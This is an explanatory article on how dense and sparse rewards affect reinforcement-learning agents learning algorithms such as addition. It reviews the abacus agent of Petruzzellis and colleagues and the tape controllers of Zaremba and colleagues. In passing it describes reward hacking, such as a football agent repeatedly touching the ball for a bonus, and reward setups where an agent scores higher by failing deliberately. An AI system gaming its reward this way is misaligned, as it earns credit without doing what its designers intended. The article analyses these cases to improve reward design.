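# Dense and sparse rewards for teaching an agent an algorithm

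## How an agent learns from reward, and what it means to learn an algorithm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The designer writes a rule that scores the agent's results instead of showing it what to do, and a learning method adjusts the agent to raise its scores. Much of the best-known work concerns games and robots, where any play that wins or any grip that holds is good enough. The standard is stricter for an algorithm such as long addition, a fixed list of instructions that must give the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs far longer than any the agent met in training. The designer can reward the agent once, when the whole answer is right, or at each step of the work, and the choice affects both how fast the agent learns and what it has learned by the end.

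### A small addition machine

In one example, an agent learns to add two numbers on a machine. The numbers are stacked in columns above an empty answer row, and a pointer starts at the rightmost column. The agent has eight actions: move the pointer left, move it right, write the last digit of the column's sum, write the last digit of one more than the sum, put up a carry mark, remove the mark, erase the answer digit, and stop. The machine does the single-digit sums, so the agent only has to learn the order of the steps.

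The target procedure is the particular algorithm that the designer wants the agent to carry out, in this case school addition. In each column, if the mark is up, the agent writes the sum plus one and takes the mark down; if not, it writes the plain sum. If the column came to ten or more, it puts the mark up. It then moves left, or stops if that was the last column. A mark still up at the end counts as a leading 1. On 476 + 358, the procedure takes ten actions: write 4, mark up, left; write 3, mark down, mark up, left; write 8, mark down, stop.

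The state is the situation in which the agent chooses an action. Here the agent sees the two digits under the pointer, any answer digit below them, the mark, whether a column remains to the left, and its last action. It does not see the other columns, so it needs the mark as a record of whether the previous column produced a carry. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and an episode is one attempt at the task, from start to end.

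The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counted for less. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) writes it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting alone favours the quicker of two solutions. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so an agent that earns nothing until it completes the task would have no reason to prefer one first move over another.

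### From reward to behaviour

Q-learning works by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each action the method compares the old estimate with what happened, namely the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, and corrects it by a fraction η of the difference:

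Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one so that it keeps exploring. Murphy works through an example with a corridor of three cells, a reward of 1 at the far end, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode, only the step out of the last cell has a value, which is 1. After the second, the step out of the middle cell has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the step out of the first cell has a value of 0.81. In this simple form the reward moves back one state per episode, so on the ten-action sum the agent would have to succeed ten times before its first action had any value. Variants that look several steps ahead spread the reward faster, but they all need a first success.

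Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of estimates. The policy is usually a neural network that gives each action a probability. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the method raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected and lowers the others. The difference between the actual and expected return is called the advantage, and in many versions a second network, the critic, estimates the expected return. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, reuses each batch for several updates and limits how far they can change the policy. It does this by clipping the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to a band around 1. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20% in one round of updates brings no further gain. If every episode in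 the batch earns zero reward and the critic has learned to expect zero, no action looks better than any other, so the rewards don't indicate how to change the policy.

### Ways of paying the agent

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) defines a sparse reward as 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. In the addition machine, the agent would receive this reward only for the answer 834. The term also covers rewards for completing a large part of a task. A dense reward arrives at many or all steps of an episode, such as a point for each action that matches the target procedure. A progress reward gives partial credit, such as a third of a point for each correct answer digit or a small reward whenever the pointer moves closer to the column that needs work next.

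Two further devices, action penalties and early termination, give no positive reward. An action penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every action. Murphy's standard example is finding a shortest path, where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. Early termination ends the episode as soon as the agent makes an error, such as writing a wrong digit in the answer row, so it can't earn any more reward on that attempt.

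Reward shaping adds rewards to those that define the task in order to speed up learning, but the added rewards can change which policy is best. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match. This would be reward hacking, which means earning high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. Potential-based shaping, one form of reward shaping, keeps the best policy unchanged by making the added reward equal to the discounted change in a score assigned to states.

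Dense rewards are also laborious to write. For a robot that opens cabinet doors, Mu and colleagues count over 100 lines of code and ten candidate terms in the hand-made reward. Their method instead learns a dense reward using two yes-or-no checks, whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open enough. A dense reward for teaching an algorithm is easier to write, because the target procedure already specifies the correct action in every state and a program can check each move against it. However, such a reward rules out every other way of adding, including better ones.

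### The search problem in numbers

Suppose that only the ten actions above count as correct, and that the agent gets a reward only after doing all ten in the right order. An agent that chooses at random picks the right action one time in eight, so it completes the sequence about once in 8¹⁰ attempts, or 1.07 billion. If the agent instead gets a reward immediately after each correct action, it needs about 8 tries to find the first action, keeps it, needs about 8 more to find the second, and so on, for about 80 tries in all. If it never repeats a choice that has already failed, the average falls to 45.

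Those are tries at a single step. If a wrong action also ends the attempt, the agent has to replay the steps it knows before it can try the next one, so it needs about 71 attempts and 400 actions in total, still far fewer than a billion.

Theorists call the sparse case a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version in which a good action moves the agent along a chain, a bad one ends its chances, and the only reward is at the far end. The probability that random play reaches the reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a harder lock, where nine of the ten actions at each step lead to a dead end. Each good step also carries a small penalty, while falling into a dead end carries none. An agent trained with PPO solved locks of length 2 but failed on longer ones because the penalties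 drove it into the dead ends. Frequent feedback can therefore be worse than none if it steers the agent away from the goal.

The billion depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real tasks. One is that only one sequence is correct. If the designer rewards the answer 834 however the agent gets it, six actions are enough: write the sum, move left, write the sum plus one, move left, write the sum plus one, stop. An agent acting at random finds that sequence about once in 262,144 attempts. Another assumption is that all eight actions are always available. Many are useless at a given step, like erasing an empty cell, and a designer can block them. Petruzzellis, Chen and Testolin (2023) did this in *Learning to solve arithmetic problems with a virtual abacus*, where an agent with eight actions learns to add on a simulated abacus. If blocking left three choices at each of the ten steps, the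 billion would drop to 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

The calculation also assumes that reward is the agent's only source of information. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a plain combination lock becomes easy once the learner can see that it has left the good chain, because each time it sees this it can rule out many policies at once. But the figure of 80 assumes that the agent keeps every step it finds. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update for one step can spoil another. This sharing can also help, because what the agent learns on one sum may carry over to the next.

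*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* offers a fairly direct comparison in practice. The 2026 paper trained models that solve puzzles by generating video, and in one experiment rewarded them only for complete success. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the success rate from 66.1 to 72.9 percent. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. A success rate of 2.4 percent is far higher than one in a billion, but it was still too low for training to help much. The method learns by comparing several attempts with one another, and at that rate a group of eight attempts, for example, would contain no successes about 82 percent of the time.

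Agents can sometimes learn from sparse reward. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 at the target, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward but reached the same performance by the end of training. Presumably it reached the target by chance often enough to start learning. Whether sparse reward works depends on how often an untrained agent succeeds, which tends to be almost never for algorithms with many steps.

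### What a correct score can hide

An agent that answers every training problem correctly may be following the target procedure, another correct procedure, or a procedure that works only on the training inputs. On the addition machine, an agent could leave the mark up whenever the next column will need it too. This gives the right answer on every input and takes eight actions on 476 + 358, where the target procedure takes ten, so the agent would earn more reward under an action penalty. If no training problem had carries in two neighbouring columns, an agent could solve every training problem without learning to put the mark up again after taking it down. It would then answer 734 on 476 + 358 instead of 834.

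Such differences occur in networks trained on examples, without reinforcement learning. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 8 + 6 = 2. Some used a procedure that resembles reading a clock, and others used a quite different one that the paper calls Pizza. Changing a network's width or the strength of one of its components could switch it from one procedure to the other. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) goes further and attributes language models' arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics".

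The obvious test is to try inputs longer than any in training. Success on them, called length generalization, is good evidence against a narrow habit, but only if the tester chooses the inputs carefully. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a network that seemed to pass this test. It learned binary addition and multiplication and worked on numbers far longer than those in its training. A year later, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) explained why random test numbers were too easy. In random binary numbers, a carry runs for k places with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a random test almost never contains a carry of more than about 20 places. Models trained on 20-digit numbers usually handled carries of length 20 but failed at 30. Some decimal multiplication models had error rates under 1 percent on random 100-digit numbers, yet one model of this kind got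 38 of the 100 single-digit products wrong when the digits were padded with leading zeros.

*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) distinguishes probabilistic length generalization, which is measured on random inputs, from robust length generalization, which must also hold on awkward inputs. It reports that the Neural GPU's binary addition generalizes to at least 2,000 digits by the first measure but at most 20 by the second. The newer agents in that paper got long symmetric examples right up to the limit of its experiments. For decimal addition, awkward inputs are easy to construct. Two random digits sum to nine only one time in ten, and those are the columns that pass on a carry only if they receive one. Six such columns in a row appear at a given place about once in a million, so a tester should include sums like 999,999 + 1 deliberately.

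Testing on long inputs cannot distinguish the target procedure from another correct one, since both pass, so the tester has to look at the actions. An agent that moves a pointer and puts up marks leaves a record that a program can compare with the target procedure line by line. At the second column, this comparison reveals an agent that has left its mark up. When the computation happens inside a network, researchers have to analyze the network's internals, and their conclusion can depend on the level of detail they examine. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm and differ only in low-level detail. The addition machine avoids most of this problem because its designer has specified in advance which actions count.

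Errors are also informative, and often easier to study. An agent that has learned the procedure but occasionally slips should make mistakes more or less anywhere. If its mistakes cluster on long carries or in one column, they suggest that its rule fails there, even when the overall error rate is below 1 percent. Petruzzellis and colleagues sorted the abacus agent's mistakes by type and by column.

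## An agent that learns addition on a simulated abacus

Petruzzellis and colleagues, at the University of Padova, built their abacus to test whether an agent could learn long additions and subtractions from reinforcement learning alone, without a model of what its actions do. If it couldn't, they wanted to know how little guidance would be enough. They wrote an algorithm for each operation, rewarded the agent for following it, and then removed parts of the reward.

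### The abacus and its algorithm

The abacus has ten columns, each with five positions for the digits 0 to 4, so it holds numbers in base 5. From left to right the columns are worth 1, 5, 25 and so on, the reverse of ordinary writing. The abacus starts at 0 and keeps a running total. Each operation adds or subtracts a number, which the agent receives one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit. In training the numbers had one to six digits.

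The agent has two pointers. The operating finger marks where the agent acts and can move up, down, left or right. The signpost marks the column the agent is working on, so that it can return there after a carry, and can move left or right. The other two of the eight actions are "move and slide", which sets the beads in the finger's column, and "submit", which signals that the current digit is finished. The addition machine described earlier did the single-digit sums itself. Here the finger's height apparently determines which digit the column will show, so the agent also has to learn that 4 + 3 leaves a 2 and a carry.

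To add 24 and 13 in base 5 (14 + 8 in decimal), the agent starts with 4 in the ones column and an incoming digit of 3. Their sum is 7, or 12 in base 5, so the agent slides the ones column to 2, moves the finger right and raises the next column from 2 to 3. It then submits. The next incoming digit is 1, so the agent raises the second column from 3 to 4 and submits again. The abacus now shows 42, or 22 in decimal.

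In this algorithm, the agent handles each carry immediately instead of leaving a mark for later. If the next column already shows 4, the agent changes it to 0 and carries to the column after that. To add 1 to 444444, the agent must move its finger six columns to the right before it can come back.

The agent sees only two columns at a time, the one under the finger and the one to its left. It remembers only its last three observations. On a long carry the signpost drops out of view, and the agent has to move left to find it again. A strip along the top of the abacus labels the columns with the repeating sequence 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, which gives the agent a rough idea of where it is.

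Petruzzellis and colleagues' pseudo-code needs some repair to work. During a carry it adds the incoming digit a second time instead of adding 1, and it has no step to move the finger right after a column without a carry. The intended procedure is clear enough from their text, and the account above follows it.

### Training

Petruzzellis and colleagues trained the agent with PPO. They also tried a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the returns. It learned extremely slowly under every reward they gave it, especially the sparser ones, so their findings about how much reward is necessary come from training with PPO.

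The program blocks illegal actions, such as moving left from the left edge, and actions that would have no effect. This reduces the size of the search, but it may also give the agent guidance that none of the experiments removed. The paper's example of an action without effect is a slide "when the abacus is already in the target configuration". If this means the column already shows the digit at the finger's height, the block is harmless. If it means the column already shows the digit the algorithm calls for, the agent can tell from the block when a column is finished. It could then slide whenever it was allowed to and submit when it wasn't.

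### What the agent is paid for

The reward function is modular, so the designer can switch each part on or off separately. The table lists the parts and what happened to each in the experiments.

| Event | Reward | Removed in an experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Any action | −0.05 | No |
| Finger moves closer to where the algorithm needs it | +0.10 | Yes, first |
| Finger moves further away | −0.10 | Yes, first |
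| Correct signpost move | +1 | Yes, second |
| Correct slide | +1 | Yes, third |
| Correct submission | +1 | No |
| Wrong slide or submission | −1, and the episode ends | No |
| Wrong signpost move | −1, and the episode ends | Apparently, with the signpost reward |

The program also allows the agent at most 32 steps to make each correct slide, which is the largest number of steps between two slides in the reference solution. The gap can be this long because the agent may have to move both the finger and the signpost back to the left edge between operations. Within this limit, an episode continues until the agent makes a mistake or the total becomes too large for the abacus.

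An agent that takes six actions to handle a digit that needs no carry earns up to +3 for the signpost move, the slide and the submission, and loses 0.30 for the actions. The action penalty is small enough that it takes 20 wasted actions to cancel the reward for one correct slide.

### What the amounts encourage

Petruzzellis and colleagues don't work out the incentives these reward values create, but they are easy to calculate if later rewards count in full. The +1 rewards are hard to exploit because undoing a correct slide to repeat it counts as a wrong slide, which ends the episode. The same applies to signpost moves and submissions.

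Finger movements are the only rewarded actions the agent could repeat. With the action penalty of 0.05, a step towards the target earns 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05 and a step back earns −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15, so a round trip totals −0.10. Without the penalty for moving away, a round trip would total zero. Without the action penalty either, it would earn 0.10, and 16 round trips in the agent's 32 steps would earn 1.60, more than a correct slide does. The +0.10 and −0.10 for movement cancel over any loop, so this part of the reward behaves like potential-based shaping without a discount.

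The +1 for a slide matters most early in training, when the agent is often wrong. If a slide is correct with probability q, its average immediate reward is 2q − 1.05. Moving the finger without a movement reward gives −0.05, so a slide is the better choice when the agent gets it right more than half the time. Without the +1, the average drops to q − 1.05, which is at most −0.05. The agent then benefits from sliding only through the later submission. Until it has made a correct submission, it learns mainly that slides risk a penalty.

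Long stretches create a different problem, because the agent can score higher by failing immediately than by trying for the next slide. Suppose the next slide is 32 steps away and the agent gets no positive reward on the way, including for movement. If it makes the slide on the last step, its total is 32 × (−0.05) + 1 = −0.6. If it wanders until time runs out, the total is −1.6. If it makes a deliberate mistake on its first step, the total is −1.05. If it tries for the slide and succeeds with probability p, its average total is p − 1.6, which is higher than −1.05 only if p is above 0.55.

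That is a worst case, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the threshold falls to about 44 percent. Success also lets the episode continue, and if continuing were worth five more points, the agent would need to succeed only about 9 percent of the time. In practice, a submission or a signpost move can give a reward of +1 during the stretch, and most slides are only a few steps apart. The trap is hardest to escape for an agent that has learned very little, because it can't yet collect the later rewards.

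The movement reward removes the trap almost completely. If the first 31 steps were all finger movements in the right direction, they would earn +1.55 instead of −1.55, and the whole stretch would total +2.5 instead of −0.6. Random wandering still averages −0.05 per step if half the steps go the wrong way. From these figures, the movement reward looks like the most useful part for long carries and resets, so the result of removing it is surprising.

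### Taking the rewards away

The agent trained with the full reward had a longest run of 515 correct operations. When Petruzzellis and colleagues removed the rewards for finger movement, the agent learned faster and its longest run rose to 1,145. When they also removed the signpost rewards, learning was slower at first and the longest run was 773. All three agents eventually solved almost every operation. Learning one operation at a time was easier: with the full reward, an agent trained only on additions reached 907, and one trained only on subtractions reached 675.

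Then they removed the reward for correct slides too, and the agent's accuracy barely improved from one epoch of training to the next.

From this they conclude that the agent needs the slide reward, the submission reward, the action penalty, and the penalty with early termination for wrong slides and submissions. But they removed only the slide reward, so the evidence doesn't show that the other three are needed. They explain in a footnote that they kept the submission reward because it carries the most important signal, and the action penalty because it shapes behaviour only indirectly. These are reasons to expect that the submission reward matters and that the action penalty matters little, but they aren't tests of either. They give no reason for keeping termination.

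Even the result for the slide reward is limited, because the agent that failed without it also lacked the movement and signpost rewards. An agent with movement rewards but no slide reward might have learned, since the movement rewards would have led it to the right column and height, and it would have received the submission reward for the finished digit.

The experiments also did not test a strictly sparse reward, which the agent would receive only after completing a whole sum. The sparsest version that Petruzzellis and colleagues tried still gave +1 after every correct digit, so the agent could receive six rewards on a six-digit number. Learning nearly stopped even with a reward per digit, so a single reward at the end would very probably have failed with the same method and penalties. But the penalties may have contributed to the poor learning, because a −1 for each wrong slide and nothing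 for a correct one gave the agent a reason to stop sliding beads. Nobody tested a version with no reward or penalty for individual slides.

The comparison between 515 and 1,145 needs some caution. Each figure is an agent's longest run at any time in training, and a maximum depends on luck and the number of attempts. An agent that fails once in 200 operations would reach 515 in about one attempt in 13 and 1,145 in about one in 310. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, and it reports no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary. The abacus probably didn't limit the runs, at least for addition, because the average number in training was about 1,950 and filling ten columns would take around 5,000 additions.

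The agent doesn't seem to need movement rewards, since it reached nearly perfect accuracy without them. The finding that it does better without them is weaker. The paper remarks that the agent was free to discover the most effective way to use the finger, but doesn't test this explanation.

### Numbers longer than any in training

To test length generalization, Petruzzellis and colleagues doubled the abacus to 20 columns and ran their best agent, the one without movement rewards, on random numbers of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 digits, with 100,000 samples at each length. Errors became more common as the numbers grew longer, but at 16 digits the agent made only 601, an error rate of 0.6 percent, or roughly one failure for every 2,700 digits.

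Sixteen-digit numbers are much longer than the six-digit numbers in the training set and don't fit on the ten-column training abacus. The 8-digit test is closer to the training conditions, because the running total could already exceed six digits during training.

The sliding window probably contributed more to this generalization than the reward did. The agent sees two columns at a time, so its view at the thirteenth column is much like its view at the third, and a rule that works in one place tends to work in the other. The authors list the window among the biases behind the result, with the position labels and the way the abacus represents numbers. They didn't test an agent that sees the whole abacus, so we don't know how much the window contributed.

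Like the random tests of the Neural GPU, this test contained almost no long carries. A carry through eight columns of 4s would occur less than once in 100,000 random 16-digit additions. The 0.6 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about long carries, which are the reason for having a signpost.

### What went wrong in the 601 failures

Petruzzellis and colleagues sorted the 601 errors by hand. Simple additions and subtractions of single digits accounted for 32.9 percent, moving the signpost right for 27.7 percent, carries for 27.3 percent and moving the signpost left for 12.1 percent. They conclude that carrying is the hardest step, and they count the rightward signpost moves as part of it, which would bring its share to 55 percent. However, in their list of rewards, the signpost moves on whenever a partial sum is done, with or without a carry. If that is how the program works, some of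 those signpost errors are unrelated to carrying, and the true share is between 27 and 55 percent.

The four printed examples show very different failures. In one, the agent adds 3 to 4 in the third column and leaves 0 instead of 2, yet it carries correctly and gets every other digit of a 17-digit answer right. In another, it computes 4 − 3 in the twelfth column as 0 and makes no other mistake. These look like isolated slips. In the third example, which is more serious, the agent handles eight columns correctly, reaches a 3 + 2 that should produce a carry, and leaves that column and all later ones unchanged. In the fourth, a borrow has to run through two columns that show 0. The agent gets the first right and the second wrong, and the four highest digits are all incorrect.

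The errors also depend on the column, though nothing in the target procedure explains why. Most occur in the second column, which receives carries from the ones column and lies just outside the agent's view at the start. From the third column on, the errors rise and fall in a repeating pattern, which the authors think is likely caused by the repeating labels along the top. The labels made learning faster and, according to the authors, helped the agent with longer numbers. But the agent's choices in a column also seem to depend partly on that column's label.

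### Did the agent learn the intended procedure?

The agent in the length test largely learned the target procedure, with a small rate of slips and some dependence on column labels. The reward left little room for anything else, because any slide, signpost move or submission that departed from the reference solution ended the episode. An agent that put off its carries until the end, for example, would have failed in training even if its final answers were right. The agent could choose its own finger movements, including detours, with a penalty of 0.05 per step. This result is weak evidence of which procedure an agent would find if the reward accepted any correct sum.

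The agent trained without signpost rewards apparently received neither the +1 for correct signpost moves nor the termination for wrong ones, so it could use the signpost in any way or ignore it. It still reached a run of 773 operations. It may have learned to mark its place with the signpost to avoid losing track during carries. But its last three observations could cover a short carry, and it could use the repeating labels to distinguish neighbouring columns. Since most carries are short, this information might have been enough for most of its sums. Petruzzellis and colleagues didn't analyze this agent's errors or report how it used the signpost, although a log of its signpost moves would show whether it was marking its place.

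More recent work makes the natural reading plausible. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) presents evidence from five settings that reinforcement learners use their surroundings as memory without being designed to. In its experiments, leaving a path behind as it moved was enough for an agent to do this.

### Agents that invent their own notation

Two of the three abacus authors had earlier worked on a task with no target procedure. In *Self-Communicating Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Develop External Number Representations* (2022), Sabathiel, Petruzzellis and colleagues trained agents to report how many objects they had seen, from 0 to 9. The agent had a finger and either a drawing tool, which could turn any cell black or white, or a simple abacus with movable tokens. At the last step, the program greyed out everything except the tool. The agent had no internal memory,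 so it could answer correctly only if it had recorded the number on the tool in some form.

The agent received a sparse reward of 1 for naming the correct number at the last step and nothing otherwise, with no penalty for actions and no reward for a sensible record. This worked with PPO, which had stalled on the full abacus with a reward for each digit. This task was much easier to get right by chance, because training began with the numbers 0 to 2, and an agent that always gave the same one of those answers would be right a third of the time. The program added the next number only after the agent succeeded in 99 percent of its test episodes. Episodes were also short, lasting only three steps when the objects appeared all at once.

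Without a target procedure, the agents' notation depended on the task and the tool. When the objects appeared all at once, agents with the drawing tool developed a distinct pattern for each number, but the patterns had no order, and nothing in the pattern for 6 showed that it was more than 5. When the objects appeared one after another, the agents had to keep a running record, and they drew roughly one mark per object, like a tally. With a one-dimensional abacus, the numbers ran in order from one end to the other. With a two-dimensional abacus, agents from different training runs filled the rows in different orders and pushed the tokens in different directions.

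All of these agents solved the task, but the notation would matter for larger numbers. Sabathiel and colleagues point out that the arbitrary codes can't extend beyond the numbers in training. An agent with the one-dimensional abacus could in theory represent larger numbers, though it couldn't name them. The abacus agents also needed fewer training rounds than those with the drawing tool to master numbers above 5, because moving one more token is the same action whatever the number. In this study the designers influenced the procedure by restricting the tool, whereas the later abacus study relied mostly on the reward.

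### Other forms of guidance

Human supervision and verbal instructions can also guide such an agent. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning in order to solve algebraic problems* (Chen, 2022), a thesis by one of the abacus authors, reports that learning on the virtual abacus was more effective with explicit human supervision than by trial and error alone. In *Exploring Natural Language-Based Strategies for Efficient Number Learning in Children* (2024), an agent builds numbers from blocks worth one, ten and a hundred, and receives descriptions and instructions in words as well as a picture.

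*Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025) instead uses worked examples, which the agent can request as it learns. In one task, the agent adds three-digit numbers the way schools teach it, from right to left with carries, in a tutoring program with seven fields. It can put any of ten digits in any field or press a "done" button, which makes 71 possible actions. If a sum required filling all seven fields in one fixed order and then pressing the button, an agent choosing at random would complete it about once in 650 trillion attempts. An abacus on which the agent enters each digit through small finger movements offers far fewer choices at each step but requires more steps.

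No published follow-up appears to have run the comparisons missing from the abacus study, such as the full reward without early termination, or a single reward for a correct total. Petruzzellis and colleagues suggested giving the agent a memory so that it could plan further ahead and learn with less guidance. They also proposed agents that can simulate the abacus internally and combine simple steps into longer routines.

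## Controllers that learn copying, addition and multiplication on tapes

The abacus agent earned its reward by matching a reference solution. In an older study, *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015) rewarded neural networks only for the digits they wrote, regardless of how they reached them. They trained the networks to copy, reverse, add and multiply by moving a reading head over the input and writing the answer on a tape. They also tested training when wrong digits could earn partial credit and when lucky guesses were more common.

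### The machine and its six tasks

The neural network, called the controller, sees one input symbol at a time. At each step it can move the reading head and can also write a symbol on the output tape. To copy a string, it moves right and writes what it reads. To reverse one, it has to move right without writing until it reaches the marker "r", then come back and write each symbol it passes. In the "walk" task, it moves right across a grid without writing until it meets an arrow, then turns in that direction and copies what it finds. The other three tasks are adding two numbers, adding three numbers, and multiplying a long number by a single digit.

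The controller has to learn the single-digit sums as well as the order of the steps. It can't write on the grid, so it must also remember the carry. Two of the three controllers, GRU and LSTM, are recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from each step to the next. The third is a feed-forward network, which has no such memory.

Each task can be solved by a finite-state automaton, a fixed list of states with rules for what to do in each and which state comes next. In the published version of the paper, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2016) estimated how many automata a brute-force search would have to cover. The walk task needs 4 states, which gives 4,096 candidates, while two-number addition needs about 30, which gives around 10²⁶².

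### What the reward has to teach

The controller learns which symbols to write through supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct digit and adjusts the network towards it. Q-learning trains only the controller's actions, which are where to move the head and when to write. The reward is 1 for each correct digit and 0 for a wrong one, and the first wrong digit ends the episode. To add 7 and 5, for example, the controller only has to learn from the reward that it should look at both digits before it writes, because supervised learning teaches it to write a 2.

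This reward is closer to a dense reward as defined earlier, although Zaremba and colleagues call it sparse. It can arrive at every step in copying, every second step in two-number addition, and every third step in three-number addition. The abacus agent almost stopped learning when it was rewarded for each digit, but it needed more actions per digit than these controllers and had no supervised signal.

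Using two signals makes the reward unreliable at first. A controller that has read the right two digits receives nothing if it hasn't yet learned their sum, and one that has read the wrong digits still receives 1 if it guesses correctly by chance. As the supervised part improves, the reward for the same head movement changes, which violates Q-learning's assumption that the rules of the environment stay fixed.

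### Three changes to Q-learning

Standard Q-learning failed on most of the tasks, so Zaremba and colleagues changed it in three ways.

The first is a discount that depends on the number of digits left to write. Without any discount, a perfect controller at the start of a 100-digit string has a return of 100 ahead of it, and at the start of a 3-digit string it has 3. The controller can't see how long the string is, so it can't predict which value is right. The new method divides each estimate by the number of digits left, V(s), and learns the result, Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) / V(s). The value it learns towards becomes

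r / V(s) + γ [V(s′) / V(s)] max Q̂(s′, a′)

With γ = 1 and five digits left, writing a correct digit gives 1/5 + 4/5 × 1 = 1. Moving the head correctly without writing gives 0 + 1 × 1, which is also 1. A correct action is therefore worth 1 at any point in a string of any length. The training program needs the number of remaining digits, and Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that using it is a weak form of supervision.

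The second change is Watkins Q(λ), a Q-learning variant that looks several steps ahead. It adds up the rewards that actually followed, until the controller takes a random exploratory action, instead of relying on the estimate for the next state. The controller explored on 5 percent of steps, so this covered about 20 steps on average. Real rewards are more reliable than estimates here because the estimates go out of date as the controller gets better at predicting digits.

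The third change is a penalty on the Q-values, κ(Σ Q̂(s, a) − 1)², where the sum runs over all actions in a state and κ sets the strength. If the correct action is worth 1, the penalty pushes the others towards 0. Zaremba and colleagues switched it on only once the controller was accurate on short problems, because using it from the start hurt learning. The penalty assumes that each state has only one correct action. If two moves are equally good, their values should add up to 2, but the penalty pushes the sum towards 1.

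### Which tasks the controllers learned

Training began with short problems and moved to longer ones each time the controller got all the held-out examples right. Zaremba and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and counted a run as successful if the controller solved all 50 test problems with 100 digits each. The table gives the share of successful runs for controllers with 200 units, which were GRUs unless marked otherwise.

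| Task | Plain Q-learning (γ = 1) | Scaled discount | Discount and Q(λ) | All three changes | All three, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse, feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Walk | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Walk, feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-number addition | 70% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
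| Three-number addition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three-number addition, easier start | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiplication | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Plain Q-learning scored 0% on reverse, walk and multiplication, and discounts of 0.99 and 0.95 didn't help. The scaled discount was enough for multiplication, but the feed-forward controllers also needed Q(λ) to learn reverse and walk. Two-number addition became reliable only with the penalty. Each entry is based on ten runs, so the difference between 60% and 70% is a single run.

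In three-number addition, every method failed unless training started with sums that had many zeros and no carries. With this order of examples, plain Q-learning did as well as the full method.

The success rate for multiplication fell from 100% at 100 digits to 0% at 1,000. Two-number addition still worked at 1,000 digits in all ten runs. If the longer test also used 50 problems, those ten controllers together wrote about half a million digits without a mistake.

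No single controller learned all six tasks. Zaremba repeats this in his thesis, *Learning Algorithms from Data* (2016), but replies that each task has a model that solves it. A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, found the results "very anecdotal" and wanted to see consistent behaviour on perhaps 20 problems. That is a fair criticism of the method as a general recipe. The experiments on the reward are more useful because they change only how the method scores a digit.

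### Partial credit for a wrong digit

Before writing, the controller assigns a probability to each of the ten digits and picks the most likely one. Zaremba and colleagues used these probabilities to test two graded rewards. The first is 1 if the correct digit is the controller's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, and 1/3 if it is the third. This reward depends on the controller's ranking, not on how close the digits are in value, so writing 7 instead of 8 earns 1/2 only if 8 was the second choice. The second reward is continuous and equals the probability the controller gave to the correct digit.

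The table shows the median training time in minutes until the controller could handle 100-digit problems.

| Task | 0/1 reward | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reverse, feed-forward | 3.1 | 3.1 | 59.7 |
| Walk, feed-forward | 11.1 | 9.5 | 250.0 |
| Two-number addition | 21.1 | 21.6 | 24.2 |
| Three-number addition, easier start | 81.9 | 77.9 | 131.9 |
| Multiplication | 24.7 | 26.5 | 26.6 |

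Credit for near misses made almost no difference. The continuous reward was slower on every task, and on reverse it took 19 times as long. For walk, the slowdown may be worse than it looks. A full training run lasted about four hours, and the figure 250.0 appears five times in the paper's tables of training times, so 250.0 is probably a time limit that at least half of the runs reached without succeeding.

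A finer reward helps only if the information it adds concerns what the learner is choosing. Q-learning has to find out where to move the head, but both graded rewards measure how well the network predicts digits, which it already learns from the supervised signal. Early in training the network ranks the ten digits almost at random, so a near-miss reward raises the share of rewarded writes from one in ten to about three in ten, whether or not the head is in the right place.

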